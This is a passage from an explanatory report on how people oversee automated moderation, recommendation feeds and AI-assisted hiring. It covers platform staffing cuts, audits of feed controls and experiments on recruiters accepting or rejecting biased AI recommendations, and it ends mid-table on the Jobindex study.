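The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some means of checking moderation by requiring the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, how accurate their automated moderation is, and how often they reverse decisions after complaints. Platforms may not leave decisions on these complaints to software alone. Reversals count only the mistakes that somebody contested, so a low number may mean that decisions were good or that users have given up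 complaining. A moderator listed under Spanish may also spend much of the day on posts from Latin America. In its report on Facebook for April to September 2024, Meta says it could not always separate Facebook's figures from those of its other services.

The Act also would not have exposed the problem BSR found, because platforms do not have to break down their staffing or accuracy for Arabic or Hebrew, which are not official EU languages.

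### Replacing moderators with AI

Platforms are cutting moderation staff. TikTok cut its trust and safety team in February 2025 and again in mid-2026, when it eliminated jobs in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* puts the planned cuts at hundreds of moderators and links them to a shift to AI. TikTok and Meta are also moving some of the work to other places rather than automating it, as they lay off hundreds of people in Ireland and Spain, the journalist Dan Israel (2026) writes in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. Some of the workers TikTok dismissed are fighting back, Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

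Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderators, such as those it pays through Accenture, and more on systems built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review. Sources differ on what Meta plans to do next. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) refers to 90% of staff, while *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the advocacy group APC, refers to 90% of moderation. These are different claims, because a company could automate 90% of its decisions and still keep many of its moderators for the hard ones.

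The case for automation is strong. Meta (2026) says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can add capacity in any of them as needed. In a broader test, one system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Software can also apply one standard to every post, whereas even the academics who judged search results for Parry and colleagues often disagreed. Automation also spares people some miserable work. Meta's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, gave "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as an example of work better suited to technology.

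In November 2026, a Meta employee told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. Other employees said the AI often missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users then found it harder to get these mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

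Both accounts could be true. Suppose AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people did in the languages that account for 90% of decisions, and 50% more in the languages that account for the other 10%. If people had made mistakes equally often in every language, the total would fall by exactly 13%. These figures are invented, but they show that Meta's average doesn't rule out the problem its employees describe. Error rates for each language could show whether the employees are right. Their evidence is also limited, since they see the cases that go wrong and have reason to worry about their jobs.

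Meta's published error rate has a similar problem. The company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). People produced hundreds of billions of items in that time. If the total were 200 billion, that rate would allow up to 200 million wrongful removals in the quarter, or about 2.2 million a day. The rate is also a poor measure of how often a removal is wrong, because most content was never a candidate for removal. Meta adds that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A fault in shared software can affect every post it handles, whereas individual moderators rarely all fail at once.

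The cuts may do the most damage in second reviews. Meta's comparison seems to concern ordinary enforcement, where AI may well be better than a hurried contractor. The best evidence for human reviewers comes from the general queue, where they overturned most of the first decisions they saw. Even if ordinary decisions contain 13% fewer mistakes, 87% of the mistakes remain, and someone has to find them. A second AI model could find some, but the models' judgments in the Brazilian search study matched one another more than they matched people's, so a second model may often repeat the first one's mistakes. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes plans to spend more on multiple reviews of the same post and to keep specialist reviewers for sensitive subjects such as activism and journalism. Those reviewers can correct a mistake only if the software sends it to them or a user appeals.

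## User controls over recommendations

Most unwanted recommendations break no rule, so moderators have no reason to act on them. Someone who is tired of cooking videos or trying to give up betting has to correct the feed themselves. On YouTube, a viewer can dislike a video, mark it "Not interested", stop recommendations from its channel with "Don't recommend channel", or delete it from their watch history.

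### What a click changes

These controls probably affect the system at different points. Blocking a channel can work as a rule that stops the candidate generator from fetching that channel's videos, or makes re-ranking drop them however well they score. Deleting a video from the history removes that viewing from the data used for predictions, but it doesn't indicate what the person dislikes, and similar videos in the history still count. A dislike or a "Not interested" click adds evidence, but the system still has to infer whether the viewer objects to the video, its maker or the whole subject.

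Recommenders get far more evidence from viewing than from clicking, because every video a person watches or skips adds some. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a person's engagement with similar content among the signals the system uses to make predictions. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice to users that the best way to shape their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

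A long viewing history can outweigh a rejection, even when the operator gives rejections a large weight. To use invented numbers, suppose a system scores each video by the probability that the viewer will watch to the end, minus five times the probability that the viewer will click "Not interested". Someone who has watched 40 cooking videos might have a 50% chance of finishing another and a 1% chance of rejecting it, for a score of 0.45. Clicking "Not interested" on one cooking video might raise the chance of rejecting the next to 4%, which cuts the score to 0.30. If the best alternative scores 0.25, the system will still recommend a cooking video.

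### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

In 2022, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published *Does this button work?*, a report on a large test of the four YouTube controls. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations and added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals or, for comparison, nothing.

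Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected. Research assistants judged how similar pairs of videos were, and Mozilla used a machine-learning model to do the same on a larger scale. The project analysed about 568 million videos.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
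| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

Blocking recommendations from a channel, the one control that can work as a rule, did best, but more than half of the bad recommendations still got through, perhaps because other channels make similar videos. Mozilla describes a viewer who removed a video from their watch history about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories and the grandmother's story again. Few viewers would expect this, but removing a video from the history doesn't record an objection to it.

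YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, said the study ignored how its systems work, according to Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say*. She also objected to Mozilla's definition of "similar", Mezha.Media reported.

The objection is partly fair. A person who rejects one video about knee surgery may be happy to see others, and Mozilla's measure would count those as failures. But it is also reasonable to want no more videos about surgery, and by YouTube's own account none of the four buttons was meant to stop them.

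Tubefilter (2022) pointed out that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, and that people chose to install the extension, so they may not have been typical viewers. Random assignment makes the comparison between the buttons valid for these volunteers, but it can't make them representative of viewers in general.

### What happens when a user keeps clicking

Liu, Wu and Resnick got a very different result for YouTube in 2023. They ran automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then used a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. These accounts did little except reject the topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept watching YouTube as usual. The researchers also counted all recommended videos on the topic, while Mozilla counted only videos similar to a rejected one. The most likely explanation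 for the gap is that the button has a small effect each time, which builds up with repeated use. But many people never use it, and 44% of the 300 American adults the researchers surveyed did not know it existed.

Kaplan and colleagues found much the same on TikTok. They gave automated accounts an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by having them search for the topic and watch 25 videos. Each account then scrolled through 200 videos in its For You feed and watched the ones on its topic. The cooking account was shown 89 cooking videos, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 89 and 3.

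The researchers then copied the accounts by replaying the viewing data that the originals had sent to TikTok. This gave them several accounts with the same history, so any later difference between the feeds came from what each account did next or from chance. In a first trial, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically no different from that of a new account. The accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested" had watched each one first, so on TikTok a click can outweigh the viewing just before it.

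In 15 longer runs across the three topics, clicking "Not Interested" reduced the unwanted videos significantly more than skipping in ten runs and about as much in five. Some accounts then went back to watching the topic. Among accounts that had only skipped, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs, meaning the account saw significantly more of it than a twin that kept skipping. Among accounts that had clicked "Not Interested", it returned in five.

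For cooking, most people would probably want this return, since tastes change and a feed should follow them. It is more troubling for betting, because someone who is trying to stop gambling but watches betting videos one evening looks, in the viewing data, much like someone whose interest in betting has returned. Betting returned less often than cooking or fitness, but it did return in two runs after skipping and in one after clicking.

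Real users may do worse than these automated accounts, because TikTok puts "Not Interested" in the Share menu or behind a long press, and few people will reject every unwanted video in a row of 200. They may also do better, because someone who drops one interest usually finds another, and the automated accounts had no new interest to replace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues add that a statistically significant change can still fall short of what a user expects. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and found that their results go out of date quickly.

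### Asking for a feed in words

Becca Ricks, who co-wrote Mozilla's report, argued that operators could ask people what they want instead of inferring it from what they watch. Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* quotes her calling the usual approach "a little bit of a paternalistic way to operate". Language models have since made it much easier for operators to ask people directly.

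Instagram launched a control called Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025 and had extended it to the main feed by June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that users see an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations. They can type in topics they want more or less of. Some recommended posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the interest behind the recommendation. Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reports that Facebook added a chatbot prompt for the same purpose in October 2026, along with follow-up questions after a user clicks "Interested" or "Not interested".

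YouTube viewers can describe a subject or a mood and save the result as a separate feed, as Sharma (2026) reports in *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed*. A viewer can keep up to three of these feeds, or eight with a Premium subscription. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* that the feeds expire after 30 days without use and that only signed-in viewers in the United States who use YouTube in English can make them.

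These controls let users explain what they object to, which the older buttons did not. A user can now say that the problem is surgery in general rather than one particular surgeon. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) also argues that typed instructions express conscious goals, while viewing data also records habits that people would like to break. It proposes a log of past instructions that users could individually strengthen, weaken or withdraw. *PILOT* (2025), a research prototype, has a similar log and lets users pause an instruction or return to an earlier version. Its language model helps people phrase their requests but never ranks the posts, so users can trace a change in the feed to a readable log entry.

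The operator still decides what a user may ask for. Instagram's control does not let people request more posts from the accounts they follow, according to Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. That is a large omission, since following an account is the clearest statement of interest most people make on Instagram. The small social network Bluesky goes much further by letting outside developers build feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes tools there that let users build their own ranking from topics, keywords and authors.

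Outsiders do not yet seem to have tested whether the typed controls on Instagram, Facebook or YouTube work. Facebook promises that recommendations will change immediately, but the first few posts after a request are a poor test because the effect may fade. Some of Mozilla's volunteers complained that unwanted videos eventually came back. In a good audit, researchers would make a request, resume the account's old viewing habits, and check the feed again after a month or two.

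These controls may have few users. Social Media Today predicted that most Instagram users would ignore Your Algorithm, as they have ignored earlier privacy and security settings, even though they want more say over their feeds. It gave no figures, but the prediction fits the survey in which nearly half the respondents had never noticed a button.

### Turning profiling off

Users can also turn off personalized recommendations altogether. European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer this option. According to The Star's *Europe is cracking down on Big Tech* (2023), Facebook and Instagram would then show posts from followed accounts, newest first, and TikTok would fill the For You feed with videos popular in the user's area and around the world.

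There seems to be no published figure for how many people have switched. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025) promotes the option as a way to avoid addictive content but gives no usage figures. The gap is surprising because the platforms must know the number and regulators could ask for it.

The nearest evidence comes from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who said that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The fall in engagement is weak evidence of what users want, since the personalised feed is built largely to raise engagement. The fall in satisfaction is a better argument for profiling, although Mosseri made it while Australia was considering whether to force platforms to offer the option. Even if few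 people chose that option, the rest might be rejecting the substitute feed rather than accepting profiling. For example, someone who wants TikTok to stop tracking their viewing may not want to watch whatever is popular nearby.

### Answers that train a recommender

Some recommenders ask people questions before suggesting anything. Fu and colleagues built one called Popcorn in 2021 to deal with popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than people's interest in them justifies. Feedback loops can make this worse, since popular items are shown more and so get more clicks. In the researchers' film data, three of the more than 15 production companies accounted for over half the entries.

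Popcorn first combines the person's answers so far with only the parts of their history that seem relevant, because someone who has watched a lot of *Star Wars* may want a little-known crime thriller tonight. It then decides whether to ask another question or make a recommendation. If it recommends, it picks the items that best match the conversation.

The second step trains the system with one reward for a successful recommendation, one for a smooth conversation, and one that rises as popularity bias falls. Each question carries a small penalty, which is five times larger if the person can't answer it. The researchers combined the rewards using a function that gives the most weight to whichever aim is going worst, so the system can't make up for a strong bias by making more successful recommendations.

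Fu and colleagues tested Popcorn on films and on businesses reviewed on Yelp. They measured how often it made a successful recommendation before the conversation reached its limit, how many turns it took, and how strongly its results favoured popular items. On both data sets, Popcorn reduced its bias towards popular items and still made good recommendations. However, they made the Yelp conversations by turning written reviews into questions and answers, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to being questioned.

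The researchers call this a human-in-the-loop system, and it is one in the machine-learning sense, because the person's answers improve the recommendations. But the person oversees very little. Popcorn chooses the questions, and the researchers decided that popularity bias was a problem and how much weight to give it. If they had removed the reward for countering that bias, people would have answered much the same kinds of questions and had no way to notice that the results leaned towards famous films. Someone overseeing the system would need to see results for many people and be able to change the reward.

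### What a user can oversee

Users can judge what they want to see better than any rater, moderator or other reviewer, including whether they have had enough cooking videos. For that narrow purpose, they can meaningfully oversee their own feeds if they have a control that works and keeps working. Evidence from TikTok suggests that even a fairly crude button can come close to allowing this, if people find it and keep using it.

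Users are badly placed to protect other people. A person who enjoys hateful videos has no reason to reject them. What a person watches also affects the feeds of people with similar tastes, but users can't see this on their own screens. In November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over its "rabbit hole effect" in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. A viewer might notice such an effect in one feed, but only comparing many feeds can show whether the system or the viewer's habits are to blame.

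Users also can't correct an omission they don't know about. If a feed shows an engineering job mostly to men, a woman who would have applied sees an ordinary feed without it and has no post to mark "Interested". She could type "engineering jobs" into one of the new controls, but only if she suspected something was missing.

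## Professionals who accept or reject a recommendation

A professional who works from a recommendation can correct it on behalf of the person it affects. For example, a recruiter can invite an applicant whom the software ranked too low, even though the applicant never sees the list. Most employers have a person review applicants before rejecting them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

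### When a second opinion helps

Many professional decisions have two possible answers, such as whether to interview an applicant or grant a loan. In these tasks, rejecting a wrong answer is enough to reach the right one. The earlier formula for accuracy after review then takes this form, for a system that is right with probability $p$ and a reviewer who wrongly rejects a share $f$ of its right answers and catches a share $c$ of its wrong ones:

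$$p(1-f) + (1-p)c$$

If a system is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer rejects 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, her decisions are right 78% of the time (0.72 + 0.06), which is worse than the system alone. The reviewer has some skill, since she is three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But right answers are four times as common, so she would have to be more than four times as likely to reject the wrong ones to improve on the system. With a system that is right 95% of the time, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

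A reviewer who accepts every recommendation leaves accuracy at $p$. Her automation bias makes the review worthless, but the decisions are no worse than the software's. A reviewer who overrides at random lowers accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time. If she rejects 45% of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations, accuracy drops from 80% to 53%.

The formula gives every mistake the same weight, no matter who is harmed. A system could be right 80% of the time and make most of its mistakes about one group of applicants, so studying discrimination requires a different measure.

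### Screening with a biased assistant

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people would correct an AI that favoured candidates of one race. They analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, from usher and housekeeper to nurse practitioner and sales engineer.

In each scenario, the participant read a job description and the résumés of five men, and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Two candidates were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). Names and memberships of student and heritage societies indicated each candidate's race. Other people had rated the work histories of these four candidates as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him.

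The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them set the bias. Everyone first screened candidates without help, then saw balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. For the moderate bias, the researchers either copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates or reversed those rates. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

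Wilson and colleagues measured the probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates. The four qualified men included two from each group, so one group always had a majority of the three choices in a valid scenario. The table compares participants' choices with how often the AI favoured White candidates.

| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
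|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they went against the bias in only 9% to 15% of scenarios.

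The 90% figure is how often White candidates are in the majority among those chosen for interview, not their share of the interview places. At that rate, each White candidate has about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has about a 55% chance, compared with about 75% for everyone without the AI. That is still a very large penalty for a candidate with an equally good résumé.

This is strong evidence that a person at the end of the process may not remove a bias, but weaker evidence that people overlook clear mistakes. The four candidates were about equally good, so no single recommendation was clearly mistaken, and a participant lost nothing by taking the two that the AI suggested. The bias was visible only across several lists, and each participant saw three lists with recommendations, one of them balanced. A recruiter who screens for the same job every week would have more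 chance to notice a pattern.

Disliking the recommendations did little to protect people from being influenced by them. Among participants who called them poor, severe bias against White candidates still lowered the probability of choosing a White majority for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias hardly changed choices when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but shifted them by about 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more easily spot a bias they already know about. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis and need a separate test.

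Half of the experiment tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. The test measures which ideas people connect, in this case race and social status, by comparing how quickly they sort words or pictures. Participants who took it before screening candidates chose candidates who defied the stereotype up to 13% more often than participants who took it afterwards.

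That 13% result is less secure than it looks. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how participants treated high-status jobs compared with low-status ones overall, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. Participants' test scores also did not predict their decisions. The exercise may have reminded people about stereotypes in general without making them better at resisting the AI.

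### Experienced staff who mostly ignored the AI

A larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found almost the opposite behaviour. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), describes how 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking staff in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants.

The applicants were real people whom the researchers had tested beforehand. For the hiring task, applicants had done as many short sums as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, each had decided how much to repay from a 100-point loan that would grow to 300 points. The HR staff earned more if the people they hired had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrowers repaid more.

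The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the applicants' results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and a score for motivation and confidence. It favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. About a third of the staff saw recommendations from each, and the rest decided alone. For each applicant, staff with an AI saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers also told them plainly whether relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

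Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, staff chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair and generic AIs equally often, although the researchers had predicted they would follow the fair one more.

The staff would have earned more by doing as the AI suggested.

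| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums done by the applicants whom HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Points repaid by the applicants whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Without an AI, the staff chose no better than chance, and having one did not help them. The AI's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had too little data to test the models on a separate group of applicants. Even so, the comparison gives little support to the idea that experienced staff add good judgment to a weak recommendation.

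In an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the staff showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. "Aversion" may be too strong, since the staff rated the AI as fairly accurate and fair. They seem to have given its advice little weight, which they could do without disliking it.

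Giving the recommendations even a little weight changed who was chosen. Staff who decided alone tended to favour women. Staff who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI were biased against women. The generic AI also reduced the chances of Italian applicants. An influence that rarely decides a case can still shift the overall results if it always works in the same direction, so a low rate of agreement does not guarantee that reviewers have kept out a system's bias.

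The fair AI did not remove the staff's own biases. German staff, for example, still favoured German applicants when they used it. Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager hires a woman only if she is at least two points better than the man, and her true score is 7 while the man's is 6. With accurate scores, the manager always hires the man. Without them, the manager might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman.

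The experiment did not show this effect. The preferences staff had stated beforehand influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. This is reassuring about one danger of fair software, but it also means the software did little to restrain the people using it.

### Whether overseers were "correct" half the time

Researchers have begun to cite the Commission's study as evidence about recommender systems, and at least one citation overstates its results. Kennedy and colleagues report that humans in the loop gave "correct" oversight only about half the time. They attribute the lapses mainly to people putting their organisation's goals ahead of responsible AI principles.

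The 55% measures agreement with the AI, not correctness. Someone who followed the generic AI's preference for men counted as agreeing, just like someone who followed the fair AI. If a system is right 80% of the time and people agree with it 55% of the time, their final accuracy could be anywhere from 35%, if they accept all its mistakes, to 75%, if they reject them all.

The full report measures how well the staff chose by the results of the applicants they picked. Those results were about what random choice would produce, and a random choice between two people is right about half the time. So "about half" may be a fair guess at how often the staff picked the better worker or borrower. It does not describe how often they upheld principles of responsible AI, which the experiment did not score.

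The explanation about loyalty comes from a separate part of the project, in which Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Several put their employer's instructions ahead of their own view of what was fair. One said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". But nobody was acting for an employer in the experiment itself. The staff kept their own earnings and had no company policy on whom to choose, so the experiment cannot show that loyalty to an organisation caused their choices.

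The Commission's report makes this mistake easy. Its main findings state that overseers go along with discrimination when it fits their organisation's norms, and its discussion supports this partly with the finding that staff followed both AIs equally. The Commission's news summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), is clearer because it presents the point about company interests as a result of the interviews and workshops.

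Kennedy and colleagues are still right to worry about conflicts of interest, because a recruiter's career depends on the employer much more than an experiment can reproduce. The thirteen interviews show that some professionals would defer to their employer, but they are too few to establish how often this happens or how many bad decisions it causes.

### Why one group followed and the other did not

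The two experiments differed in many ways, so it isn't certain which difference mattered. The most important was probably how the candidates compared with each other. Wilson and colleagues made them equally good, so participants could use a recommendation to break a tie. The Commission's applicants differed in age, education, income and other respects, and the staff had opinions about all of these, so following the AI often meant passing over an applicant they preferred.

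The displays also encouraged different behaviour. Participants in the American study had four minutes to review five résumés, so a simple recommendation saved them work. The European staff saw only six facts about each applicant, which are quick to compare without help. The researchers had also asked the staff beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred and shown them their answers in a table, which may have made them more inclined to use their own criteria.

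The explanations in the European study may also have lowered trust by making the AI seem simpler than it was. They showed the AI's grades one characteristic at a time, and some interviewees concluded that it could not consider how the characteristics interact and that they could do this better themselves. In fact, the model could combine the characteristics in complicated ways, and Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified display encouraged the wrong impression.

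Experience may have mattered as well. The American participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and many had little or no hiring experience. Most of the Europeans had worked in HR or banking for at least three years. They rated their confidence in their choices at about 3.3 out of 4, although those choices were no better than chance. People that confident often overrule good advice.

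Pay is a less convincing explanation. The Americans received a flat $8.65, while the Europeans earned more for choosing well, which should have made the Europeans more willing to follow an AI that chose better than they did. But the reward was small. HR staff would have earned only about 84 cents more on average by picking the generic AI's favourites, and they got no feedback during the task that might have shown them how much money their own judgment was costing them.

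Finally, the severe bias in the American study was much stronger than any bias in the European one. An AI that recommends every candidate from one group can shift decisions substantially even if people resist it somewhat. The European study's generic AI weighed gender and nationality against other characteristics, so the group it favored varied from one pair of candidates to the next.

A better test would change one of these things at a time, for example by giving experienced recruiters the résumés from Wilson and colleagues' study and paying them for good choices. Both studies were also online experiments with no real job at stake, unlike the field study at the Danish job site Jobindex. For now, the two experiments are better evidence that reliance depends on the setting than that professionals generally trust AI too much or too little.

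### Better software and less effort

Reliance can also depend on how good the software is. In an earlier field experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to an account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Their judgments could be checked against real scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills.

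Dell'Acqua began with a mathematical model of effort. Like Sterz and colleagues, he argued that people have less reason to check a system as it gets better. A better AI can then lead to worse decisions overall, because the recruiter stops contributing their own judgment.

Suppose one recruiter uses a system that is right 75% of the time. She stays alert, rejects only 5% of its right answers and catches 60% of its mistakes, so 86% of her decisions are right. Another recruiter accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 85% of the time, so 85% of his decisions are right. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ten-point improvement in the software can disappear if the person using it stops checking.

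The experiment supported the model. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed recommendations blindly and made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI. They also failed to improve with practice, while recruiters with the weaker AI got better at working with it. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, claims that the better AI was also worse than having none, but Big Think compares only the two AIs.

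The experiment gives employers reason to doubt that a reviewer who was useful with last year's system will be just as useful with this year's. It doesn't justify buying worse software. In the invented example, the alert recruiter is more accurate by only one point, and she has to keep up her effort through every résumé. If the better system were right 90% of the time, accepting all its recommendations would be more accurate than her decisions.

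### Recruiters' sense of control

In all three experiments, the recommendation arrived just before a decision. Recruiters now use generative AI much earlier, to decide what a job requires and how to judge the people who apply. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people who do recruiting work in the United States about this change. Most insisted that they made the decisions and that AI only helped with minor tasks, but their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise.

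One director of recruitment said that his team did not use AI for any real hiring decisions. But its AI tools transcribed conversations with the hiring manager, identified the main themes, and helped write the interview questions and the rubric for scoring answers. He said the results needed little further work from the team. Another recruiter put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but people rarely read them.

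Some recruiters left the screening to software. One used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, and she moved those applicants on to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot followed her instructions. Another trusted her filtering tool enough that she saw no need to check whom it had rejected.

Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the information on which people base their decisions. A recruiter who reads only a summary can reject the candidate, but she cannot easily notice that the summary left out the candidate's best answer. If the AI also wrote the rubric, the rubric and the summary may leave out the same things.

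The accuracy formula can show how much this matters. If a reviewer sees only a share $v$ of the decisions, and the system is equally accurate on those she sees and those she doesn't, the final accuracy is

$$p + v\,[(1-p)c - pf]$$

A good reviewer might reject 5% of right answers and catch half of the wrong ones, which would raise a system's accuracy from 80% to 86% if she reviewed every decision. If she reviewed only a fifth of them, accuracy would rise to about 81%. In hiring, partial review also leaves one kind of error uncorrected, because a recruiter who sees only the shortlist can remove a weak applicant but cannot restore a strong one whom the filter rejected.

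Surati and colleagues did not observe any hiring, so they can't show that different people would have got the jobs without AI. They also chose interviewees who already used it, and only 19 of the 560 people they contacted through LinkedIn took part. Still, there is good reason to question recruiters' sense of control. In the Commission's experiment, staff who reported relying more on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations, so people seem to have little insight into how much a recommendation affects them.

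Many recruiters also had little say over whether to use these tools. One said her company was asking staff to use AI, and another said using it more would be a corporate goal for the following year. Others needed help with large numbers of applications, many written or polished with AI. Recruiters had become suspicious of résumés that matched a job too well, and one treated bold type as a warning sign.

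This distrust pushed some of them back towards gut instinct and judgments about whether a candidate would fit the company's culture. Such judgments leave plenty of room for bias, as one recruiter admitted about her own. AI sometimes countered this bias. One executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because a member of her team already knew the woman, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well on a take-home test.

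The danger may be greatest for new recruiters. Surati and colleagues found signs that people were losing skills, especially in junior roles, although some also used AI to learn about unfamiliar technologies and jobs. One recruiter doubted that people who had entered the profession that year took as many notes as their predecessors. Someone who has always worked from summaries has had less practice listening closely to candidates, and will find it harder to tell when a summary is wrong.

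## Working arrangements that make human review better or worse

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can start from a recommender system's list of candidates or ignore it and search for themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the two approaches across 58,765 real jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025.

### Recruiters with and without a list

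For each job, the software compares the text of the advert with more than 180,000 CVs in a database and recommends 100 candidates. The recruiter can either check this list and pick people from it before searching the database for more, or skip the list and only search. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. They contacted an average of about 23 people per job. The results pages hid candidates' names, photos, ages and genders.

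Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a ratio of selection rates:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man})}$$

A ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters contacted 8 of every 1,000 women in the database and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8. To score the system alone, Kaya and Bogers counted its top candidates for each job as contacted, up to the number the recruiter had actually contacted. The figures below are averages over the 27 months.

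| Who made the selection | Ratio |
|---|---|
| System alone, all jobs | 0.699 |
| System alone, jobs where recruiters checked the list | 0.710 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| – their picks from the list | 0.791 |
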